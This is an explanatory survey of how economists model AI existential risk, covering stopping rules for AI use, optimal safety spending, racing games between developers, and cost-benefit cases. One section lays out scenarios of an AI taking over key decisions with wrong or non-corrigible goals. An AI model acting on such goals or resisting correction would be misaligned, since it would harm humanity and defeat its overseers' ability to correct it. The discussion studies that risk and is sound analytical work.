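# How economic and decision-theoretic methods are used to analyse AI risk and governance

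## What do economists and decision theorists ask about AI risk?

Economic and decision-theoretic research on AI risk applies models of choice, growth and strategy to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Economists write most of it, and philosophers and decision theorists write the rest. The field is young. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists safety risks as one of nine "grand challenges" for economists, alongside more familiar subjects such as growth and the distribution of income. Transformative AI here means, roughly, AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

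The danger is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys nearly all of humanity's future welfare. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, follow the philosopher Toby Ord and include futures in which people survive but can never escape a drastically worse condition. Other authors narrow the idea to fit their mathematics. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, mean a collapse after which no firm earns anything again. The same probability can therefore refer to different events in different papers.

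Most of these authors expect that such a catastrophe, if it comes, will result from a failure of alignment. For Gan, alignment means making models pursue the goals their developers intend. Growiec and Prettner set a higher standard, requiring an AI's goals to be compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. An AI that carried out a company's plan to dodge safety rules would meet Gan's definition but not theirs. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) credits the economists Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit with a matching distinction between alignment with an operator and alignment with society. Economists are familiar with this gap because much of their subject concerns the difference between what is profitable for a firm and what is good for everyone else.

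Several features of AI risk make economic methods relevant. The stakes are so large that a small change in probability can outweigh a large change in income. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. The decisions lie with several companies and governments that watch one another, and the harm from one developer's mistake would fall on people who had no say in it. But Jones (2025) at first thought the question in the paper's title, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, was too open-ended for standard economics. The Covid-19 pandemic, in which countries gave up several percent of a year's output to reduce a risk of death, suggested a way to approach it.

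### Three kinds of question

Some researchers study how much risk a society should accept in return for growth and better medicine, how much it should spend on safety, and how fast it should develop AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) looked for the conditions under which rapid AI progress should continue or stop. Growiec and Prettner approach similar questions by asking what a "benevolent social planner" would choose. This planner is an imaginary decision-maker who cares about everyone's welfare and has the power to act on it. The difference between the planner's choice and what actually happens shows how much there is for policy to correct.

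Other work tries to predict what self-interested firms and states will do, and which rules would change their behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A planner could order the pause, but two firms that both want one may still fail to reach it, and a model of strategy has to explain why.

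A third group of papers treats the AI itself as the decision-maker and examines how a rational artificial agent would behave. Growiec and Prettner rely on two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so an intelligent agent won't necessarily have good intentions. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any open-ended goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources. In a related approach, economists treat the AI as a delegate, much like an employee whose interests may differ from the employer's. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* takes this approach to study how the AI delegate uses resources, whereas most earlier economic models dealt with human decisions to develop or adopt the technology.

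### Tools for weighing a gamble

The basic tool is expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and adding up the results. The best choice is the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella gives a utility of 5 whatever the weather, getting wet gives 0, and walking dry with free hands gives 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it is better to take it.

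If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the better choice is to leave it. Likewise, a decision about AI risk depends on how much worse extinction is than ordinary life and how much better abundance is, not just on their order.

Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, wrote both of Jones's models as one expected-utility problem with two states of the world. Society picks an action $a$, such as an amount of AI use or of safety spending, to maximise

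$$\pi(a)\,u_{C}(a) + \bigl(1-\pi(a)\bigr)\,u_{N}(a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of catastrophe, $u_C$ is utility if it happens and $u_N$ is utility if it does not. Much of the literature consists of different ways to fill in those three terms.

Expected utility theory can be used to advise people on how to choose or to predict how they will choose. Its predictions often fail, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory points out that this does not settle whether people ought to follow it. The companion entry on rivals to expected utility (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends, then sets out four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities and very large values are both hard to avoid when analysing human extinction.

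**Diminishing marginal utility** means that each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 on average, but buying it makes sense for a rich man and not for a poor one. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a person with 10,000 ducats who buys the ticket is as well off as if they had about 4,600 for certain, less than half of what they started with. A person with a million ducats gains slightly, because buying the ticket is as good as having 1,000,950 for certain.

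Economists usually describe how fast the value of money falls with a single number, the curvature parameter $\gamma$ (gamma). Doubling a person's consumption divides the value of one more dollar by $2^{\gamma}$: by two if $\gamma$ is 1, by four if it is 2. Jones used the standard formula

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

with $\log c$ in place of the fraction when $\gamma = 1$. Here $c$ is consumption, and the constant $\bar{u}$ fixes how good life is compared with death, which counts as zero. When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units of utility, without end. When $\gamma$ is 2, a first doubling from $c = 1$ adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, the next 0.125, and even infinite wealth never adds more than 1 in total. Any value above 1 puts a ceiling on how good wealth can make life. That makes an innocent-looking parameter very powerful. *The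 Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes growth models in which a society turns from growth towards safety as it gets richer, and in which the size of that turn depends strongly on the curvature.

**Discounting** reduces the weight of later benefits. In his 2025 paper, Jones multiplied a benefit's weight by 0.99 for each year of delay, so a benefit ten years away keeps 90 percent of its weight and one a century away keeps 37 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit a century away keeps about 5 percent. The rate also determines how much future value there is to lose. A constant yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth about 100 times its yearly value at a rate of 1 percent, and about 33 times at 3 percent. Discounting can reflect impatience, but Jones noted that the same factor can also represent the chance that another disaster, such as an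 asteroid strike, cuts the future short.

The **value of a statistical life** is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. If 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. The agency has proposed changing the term because it wrongly suggests the sum that someone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

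Governments use such figures routinely. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* applies the method to airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is about $1.2 million per life saved, well below both of the department's values.

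Extending the figure from airbags to AI is a stretch, though, because people may not value a large risk in proportion to a small one. The EPA's regulations typically change a person's yearly risk by at most 1 in 1,000, whereas Jones priced a 1 percent risk at 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. Lashkari raised a different doubt, asking whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual or whether something further is lost.

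The last tool of this group handles danger that builds up over time. The **hazard rate** is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Add up the hazard over a period to get the cumulative hazard $H$. The probability of catastrophe within the period is

$$1 - e^{-H}.$$

In Gan's example, the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, so $H$ is 0.12 and the probability is about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard matters only if the world has survived the previous months. Over five years at the same rate, $H$ is 0.6 and the probability is 45 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an $H$ of about 1.39.

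The effect of slower development depends on the type of hazard. State risk accrues for as long as a given level of technology exists, so extra months add to it. Transition risk, which Gan calls "step hazard", comes from moving to a new level, regardless of how long is spent there.

### Tools for several decision-makers

An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose a shortcut earns a firm $10 million but carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $5 billion of damage, of which the firm would bear $100 million. The firm counts only its own expected loss of $1 million, so it takes the shortcut. A planner would forbid it, because the expected loss to everyone together is $50 million.

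UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which an AI catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one causes it. A firm therefore can't protect itself from the disaster by dropping out of the race.

Expected utility works well on its own when the risks don't depend on another agent's decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a traveller choosing between a safe bridge, a bridge under falling rocks and a bridge full of cobras. A traveller who knows the odds for each bridge can compare them. This method fails if an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, because the pursuer is trying to guess which bridge the traveller will choose. Game theory deals with cases like this, where each agent's best action depends on what the others will do.

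A **best response** is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. An **equilibrium** is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the example below, two AI developers can each race (develop at full speed) or pace (hold back so that safety work can keep up). The payoffs are invented, and Firm A's is listed first in each pair.

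| | Firm B paces | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better to pace if B paces (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 0). The same goes for B, so the game has two equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race. Each firm prefers the first but may end up in the second because the firms don't trust each other. If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing becomes the best response whatever the other firm does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for both to race, and each gets 2 when both could have had 4.

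Reassurance may be enough in the first version, but the second requires a change in the payoffs. A fine of 3 on any firm that races would be enough, because racing alone would then yield 2, racing together would yield −1, and pacing would be best whatever the other firm did. According to the encyclopedia, armies long applied the same principle by executing deserters. Both situations can arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model. When risk is low relative to profit, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does, but when risk is high, each would stop if and only if its rival stopped too.

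### Where the methods came from

Hardly any of these methods were developed for AI. Jones traces the pricing of mortality risk to earlier economists, including Sherwin Rosen, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel. Richard Posner in 2004 and Jason Matheny in 2007 used such values to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid various existential risks.

The treatment of catastrophe as a hazard comes from environmental economics. Gan cites work going back to Maureen Cropper in 1976, in which the probability of disaster depends on a stock that a planner controls, such as accumulated pollution. Gan adds a second stock, safety knowledge, which lowers the danger. Another idea comes from Martin Weitzman's 1974 comparison of prices and quantities. When a regulator fixes one outcome under uncertainty, some other outcome will vary unexpectedly.

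Models of racing grew out of research on patent races around 1980, which Fudenberg helped develop. In the new paper, he and Koh keep the rivalry but add a disaster that threatens both firms, so the main unknown becomes how far the firms develop the technology before they stop.

The analysis of AI races is based on game theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first put into general mathematical form in 1944. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Game theory*, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, took up the subject because of its possible use in global nuclear strategy. John Nash developed the Nash equilibrium at around the same time.

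### What a model of this kind is for

These models show what follows from stated assumptions but do not measure the risk, and even a precise result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. Jones says in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the paper offers no exact answer and that its yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are "completely made up". Gan's scenario takes its numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes.

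Lashkari argues that a shortage of data is no reason to abandon an important problem. That seems right, provided that readers treat the results as conditional on the assumptions. It helps to change one assumption at a time and see whether the conclusion changes, as it did in the umbrella example. A conclusion that holds across a wide range of inputs deserves more confidence than one that holds only for a particular value of $\gamma$.

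Some authors also make claims about the world. Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity invests far too little in AI safety, and they report that this result holds across many parameter values. But their conclusion also depends on facts from outside the model, including whether more money for safety research would lower the danger.

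## How much AI risk is worth accepting, and how much is worth paying to reduce it?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has built a model for each of these questions. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in 2024, AI brings both faster growth and danger, and a planner decides how long to keep accepting the danger for the sake of growth. In his 2025 paper, AI development goes ahead whatever the planner does, and the planner decides how much to spend on making it safer.

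### When to switch the AI off

In the first model, a planner can run an advanced AI for $T$ years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate $g$ of 10 percent a year, and humanity faces a state risk, with a hazard $\delta$ of 1 percent a year. To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Society survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$, and the survivors then consume $c = c_0e^{gT}$ every year, with no further growth. The planner chooses $T$ to maximise

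$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\!\left(c_0e^{gT}\right).$$

The discount rate and the size of the population only multiply this expression, so they don't affect the best $T$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $g\,c\,u'(c) = \delta\,u(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the utility of a little extra consumption. Rearranged, this is the stopping rule:

$$v(c) \equiv \frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

The left side, $v$, is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones values the life of an American with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so $v$ is roughly 6 today.

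Another year of AI raises consumption in every later year by 10 percent ($g$), but it also adds a 1 percent chance ($\delta$) of losing all those years. Since a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption ($v = 6$), the expected loss equals 6 percent of consumption, and the planner keeps using AI. As people get richer, $v$ rises, and the planner stops when it reaches $g/\delta = 10$, where the gain and the loss are equal.

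With logarithmic utility, $v$ equals 6 plus the logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown since the start. For $v$ to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 percent a year. The chance of surviving those years is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67 percent, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption.

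If the hazard is 2 percent, $g/\delta$ is only 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on. At 1.25 percent, the planner runs it for 20 years, and the hazard must be below 1.67 percent for the planner to use it at all. Because the 1 and 2 percent figures were invented, the model can't be used to determine whether the right answer is 40 years or none.

Curvature matters just as much. These are the results for a hazard of 1 percent:

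| Curvature $\gamma$ | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of AI | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With $\gamma = 2$, $v = 7c - 1$, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. Extra wealth soon adds little to a person's well-being, while their risk of dying stays the same.

The same formula shows why people might disagree about the gamble. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to take it than rich people. For someone with half the average American consumption, $v$ is 2.5, so running the AI looks worthwhile at any hazard below 4 percent a year. For someone with twice the average, $v$ is 13 and the limit is below 0.8 percent. A model with a single planner leaves out this disagreement.

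Lashkari, discussing Jones's work at a meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), included a calculation that casts doubt on the cautious rows of the table. In this model, a 1 percent rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by $\gamma + 1/v$ percent, where $\gamma$ is the curvature. Studies put the actual rise at between 0.5 and 1 percent, which implies a curvature of only about 0.3 to 0.8 when $v$ is 6.

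With a curvature of 0.8, for example, $v$ starts at 6 and drifts down towards 5 as people get richer. Because it never reaches 10, the planner never switches the AI off, even though extinction becomes almost certain. Jones considers only values of 1 and above, in line with most of macroeconomics, and Growiec and Prettner cite other studies that support that range, but the evidence still conflicts. Still, if a utility function implies accepting near-certain extinction for limitless wealth, it is probably wrong at extreme incomes.

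### What longer lives do to the answer

Jones's richer version replaces the yearly hazard with a transition risk. Society either adopts AI for good or never does, and adoption carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. If people survive, growth rises from 2 to 10 percent. AI may also halve the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If $U_0$ is total welfare without AI and $U_{AI}$ is total welfare with it, the highest acceptable risk is

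$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U_0}{U_{AI}}.$$

Jones also calculated this limit for a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once.

| Curvature $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Singularity | Singularity and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If the curvature of utility is 2, going from 10 percent growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk of extinction by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. Longer life and extinction are "in the same units", as Jones puts it, so the limit on how much wealth can benefit a person doesn't limit the value of extra years.

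Most of the jump comes from a lower discount rate. The model discounts the future at 1 percent plus the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the total from 2 to 1.5 percent. This makes a constant stream of benefits a third more valuable, and a planner would accept a 25 percent chance of losing them in exchange for that increase.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowered the discount rate until the future counted almost in full. In the singularity case with a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI didn't improve health. If it did, the acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 percent, because the total discount rate dropped from 0.55 to 0.05 percent and the future with AI became about 11 times as valuable.

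Part of this effect comes from population growth, since births continue at the same rate while fewer people die. When Jones held the number of births fixed, doubling everyone's lifespan still justified a risk of up to 50 percent. Nick Bostrom has since argued for a threshold as high as 97 percent, based on much larger gains in lifespan.

These high limits all depend on the medical progress being impossible without the dangerous AI. If slower or safer methods could also halve the death rate, $U_0$ should include that improvement too, and the case for taking the risk would be much weaker.

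### Scenarios after an AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner break the gamble into stages. Transformative AI arrives with probability $p_1$ and takes over the important decisions with probability $p_2$. Its goals are wrong from the start with probability $p_3$. If they are right at first, the AI may still be non-corrigible, meaning that it can't revise its goals when circumstances change or an error comes to light. The probability of that is $p_4$. Altogether,

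$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4.$$

If all four probabilities were one half, for example, the first path would contribute 12.5 percent and the second 6.25 percent.

The model also assumes that only an AI takeover can produce the explosive growth that makes the gamble tempting. While people make the decisions, they are a bottleneck, and growth stays at its historical 1.75 percent a year. Once AI runs everything, the economy can grow as fast as computing hardware accumulates, perhaps 20 to 30 percent a year. Tying fast growth to a takeover is a strong assumption, and the takeover would be much less attractive to a reader who expects fast growth under human control.

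There are five ways for a takeover to go wrong:

- The AI may care about something unrelated to people, such as making paperclips.
- Its picture of human welfare may omit a necessity, such as oxygen or fresh water.
- Its picture may include something lethal, such as a new drug that produces bliss.
- Growth may have side effects that build up until they threaten survival.
- The AI may simply stop working after people have come to depend on it.

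Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much of this danger a planner would tolerate. With 30 percent growth, a discount rate of 3 percent and logarithmic utility, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent, but the limit falls to about one in a hundred thousand if utility has a curvature of 2. If the takeover is certain to lead to extinction eventually, this more cautious planner agrees to it only if extinction comes at least 379 years later. If the hazard rises steadily as the economy grows, the planner never agrees.

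Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risk of one in a hundred thousand is far below Jones's limit of 5 to 7 percent for the same curvature because of a scaling choice, not realistic risk aversion. In their utility function, life has zero value at bare subsistence, and the figures in their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At a curvature of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones, and people have almost nothing to gain from more wealth. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption at the start, the same equations give a tolerable risk of about 8 percent, and the 379 years shrink to about 85.

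The results on willingness to pay hold up better. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life only lowers this to about 80 percent. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year. Giving up 87.5 percent divides consumption by eight, and growth would return it to its original level in seven years.

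Growiec and Prettner argue that the world underinvests in reducing catastrophic AI risk because the roughly $50 million it spent in 2020 is far below this price. But the 87.5 percent is the price of complete safety, which no one can provide, and a budget has to depend on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones's 2025 model includes the effect of the money. People have income $y$, spend $x$ of it on safety and consume the rest, $c = y - x$. At the end of a period of some years, extinction happens with probability $p(x)$, which falls as spending rises. If it doesn't happen, people enjoy the rest of their lives, worth $V$, which the factor $\beta$ discounts to the present. They choose $x$ to maximise

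$$u(y-x) + \bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)\beta V.$$

At the best choice, the last dollar of safety costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected life:

$$u'(c) = -p'(x)\,\beta V.$$

Multiply both sides by $x$ and divide by $c\,u'(c)$. If $s$ is the share of income spent on safety, then $x/c$ equals $s/(1-s)$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times p(x) \times \frac{\beta V}{c\,u'(c)}.$$

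The first factor, $\eta$, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The second is the risk itself, and the third is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. For a quick estimate, Jones takes 0.01 for the first and 1 percent for the second. The third is about 180, from $10 million divided by a yearly consumption of $56,000. The product is

$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%.$$

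The figure for the value of life is based on decades of research, and the 1 percent is lower than most estimates from surveys of AI researchers. The 0.01 is a guess, and Lashkari's slide reproducing the calculation has two question marks over that step.

For the full solution, Jones needs a formula for how the risk responds to money. If society spends a share $s$ of GDP every year for $T$ years, it can be written as

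$$p = p_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi(1-\xi)^{Ts}\right].$$

Here $p_0$ is the risk with no safety spending, $\varphi$ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and $\xi$ is the fraction of the removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. The baseline sets $p_0$ at 1 percent, $\varphi$ and $\xi$ at one half, and $T$ at ten years. It also sets the curvature at 2 and gives no weight to future generations.

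The best spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Over ten years this adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk, lowering the probability of extinction from 1 to 0.67 percent. This spending level is almost nine times the quick estimate because $\eta$ is 0.275 at this solution, compared with 0.01 in the quick estimate.

Jones varied one assumption at a time:

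| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) | Remaining risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
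| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Spending on reducing AI risk falls if money is much less effective than in the baseline, because it then achieves too little to be worth much, and also if money is much more effective, because a smaller amount is enough.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn parameter values. For example, the initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the fraction of it that spending could remove ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 13 percent.

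In Jones's model, spending nothing is optimal when even the first dollar isn't worth spending, which happens when $\xi T \times \text{WTP} < 1$. WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, WTP is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 and some spending is worthwhile. Spending would not be worthwhile if it were a fifth as effective, or if the initial risk were 0.1 percent.

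### Adding up the bill

These numbers are inconsistent. People would pay 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk, but the recommended programme costs 1.58 years of GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. If GDP per person is $85,000, spending 15.8 percent of it each year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Cutting risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person, at $10 million per life.

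The problem seems to be the factor $T$. Ten years of spending provides ten times as much safety as one year and costs ten times as much. The zero-spending condition includes the extra safety, but the model counts only one year's lost consumption against a value of life measured in single years. Counting the cost of all ten years cancels the $T$. The left side of the condition is then 0.3, and the best spending at the baseline is zero. The quick estimate needs a similar correction, because its 1.8 percent is about $1,000 per person in total, not per year.

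Safety spending may still be worthwhile. With an initial risk of 5 percent, the lower of the median answers in a large survey of AI researchers, the corrected equation again gives an optimal level of around 8 percent of GDP a year. The formula also assumes that small budgets achieve little. In the baseline, the first 1 percent of a year's GDP eliminates only 0.7 percent of the removable risk, but the first few billion dollars could plausibly do much more where hardly anyone has worked on a problem. The case for spending therefore depends on the risk being higher than 1 percent or on early gains being cheap, and Jones's simulations are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

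### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the first reductions in catastrophic risk are cheap. They apply the US government's standard cost-benefit analysis and count the full cost of reducing the risk.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent for the century and 1.85 percent for a decade. Such an event would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so an American's risk of dying in one within ten years is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

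Shulman and Thornley propose measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, which they expect to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the whole benefit arrives ten years late and is discounted at 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion, about $517 billion of which goes to Americans alive today. Under the assumptions they consider most realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

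The weak point is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which they defend as a low bar but don't derive. In Jones's baseline formula, spending $400 billion, about 1.4 percent of a year's US GDP, would reduce the risk by only 0.005 percentage points. The two papers therefore differ about twentyfold on how much each dollar spent on safety reduces risk, and neither has data to settle the difference.

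Most of the money would go to biological defence, including about $120 billion for a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion. By the same conservative arithmetic, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. An effect of that size seems easier to believe in than any particular estimate of how well safety research works.

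None of this gives any weight to people who don't yet exist, and including them quickly raises the stakes. When Jones included just one future generation, the same size as the present one, optimal spending on reducing the risk nearly doubled to 29.5 percent of GDP. Longtermists, who place great moral importance on the distant future, may count vastly more people.

Shulman and Thornley think that an argument of this kind has implications too extreme to guide a democracy. If the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on the living for a tiny reduction in risk. It might pay researchers to abandon any slightly dangerous field, or cut pensions and medical care to build self-sufficient underground colonies. Voters would remove a government that did this. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis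 could survive elections and would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Longtermists could still try to persuade people to pay for additional measures, such as refuges, that do little for anyone alive now.

### Objections at the NBER

Lashkari praised the 2025 paper as "admirably bold" and then questioned most of its foundations.

Covid killed identifiable people, and economists could measure what the response cost. An AI catastrophe is more speculative, and it is less clear what spending to reduce the risk would achieve. Climate change may be a closer parallel to AI risk, although its trends are easier to predict. Lashkari also mentioned disasters that don't end in death, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power, whose harm can't be measured using the value of a life.

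Jones already concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether giving up 4 percent of GDP was the right response. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues found that Americans would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a Covid death rate of 0.44 percent. The pandemic analogy mainly suggests a method, so its flaws don't invalidate the model. The objection that the investment is vague is harder to answer. Shulman and Thornley list prices for particular measures, but their AI items are broad headings such as alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) and governance.

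In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones had already raised Lashkari's doubt about whether extinction is just the sum of individual deaths. A person who cares only about their own survival would see no difference between a 10 percent chance of extinction and the certain death of a random 10 percent of people. Many people feel that the first is worse, and Jones accepts that this could justify more caution. Growiec and Prettner cite a related argument that natural selection should make creatures more averse to dangers that hit everyone at once. If extinction is worse than the deaths it consists of, the models understate the case for spending on safety, so this objection doesn't weaken the claim that society spends too little on it.

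The third objection is more serious. Jones treats safety spending as separate from AI development, but Lashkari observed that most of the measures in a prominent 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers would affect development too. A safety rule that slows AI down also reduces growth and delays cures. If safety research makes AI more useful, it may pay for itself but also bring the danger closer. A safety budget of 15.8 percent of GDP would also have been many times larger than total investment in AI, which was about 1 percent of US GDP when Lashkari spoke.

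Treating the two decisions separately is arguably a reasonable first step for evaluating an extra dollar of research at today's budgets, because spending that little more would barely affect anything else. But the programmes in the model are so large that the two decisions have to be made together.

Lashkari's last main objection was that the model assumes society makes a single choice and never learns anything. In reality, evidence about the danger will arrive while people are deciding how far to go. Since extinction is irreversible, it can be worth waiting for that evidence even when the gamble looks favourable today. A one-shot model leaves out this benefit, so it is a poor guide to timing, though it can still show which assumptions matter most.

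### Growth without AI, and a pause for safety

In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) made the first of Jones's models more realistic in two ways that bear on these objections. In the original, growth stops when the AI is switched off, which makes the loss from switching it off look very large. Houlden let the economy grow at 2 percent a year without AI and spread the danger over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal period of AI use fell from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another the planner never switched the AI on.

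A version with exactly logarithmic utility shows why. Write $g_0$ for growth without AI and $\rho$ for the discount rate. The planner now stops when

$$v(c) = \frac{g-g_0}{\delta} - \frac{g_0}{\rho}.$$

The benefit of AI is now only the growth that it adds, which is 8 percentage points rather than the full 10. The second term appears because extinction would now also destroy the ordinary growth still to come. With a hazard of 1 percent, the planner runs the AI for 15 years at a discount rate of 4 percent, for 10 years at 2 percent and not at all at 1 percent. The discount rate can therefore determine whether the planner uses the AI at all, although it made no difference in Jones's simple model.

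Houlden also considered a pause before deployment, during which safety research lowers the later hazard. In the example, AI raises growth to 30 percent, and a six-month pause delays that growth but cuts the yearly hazard from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause improved welfare only when utility had little curvature and either the discount rate was low or the larger safety gain applied. In the best case, the pause raised the discounted value of the future by 3.27 percent, while the losses in other cases were around 0.4 percent.

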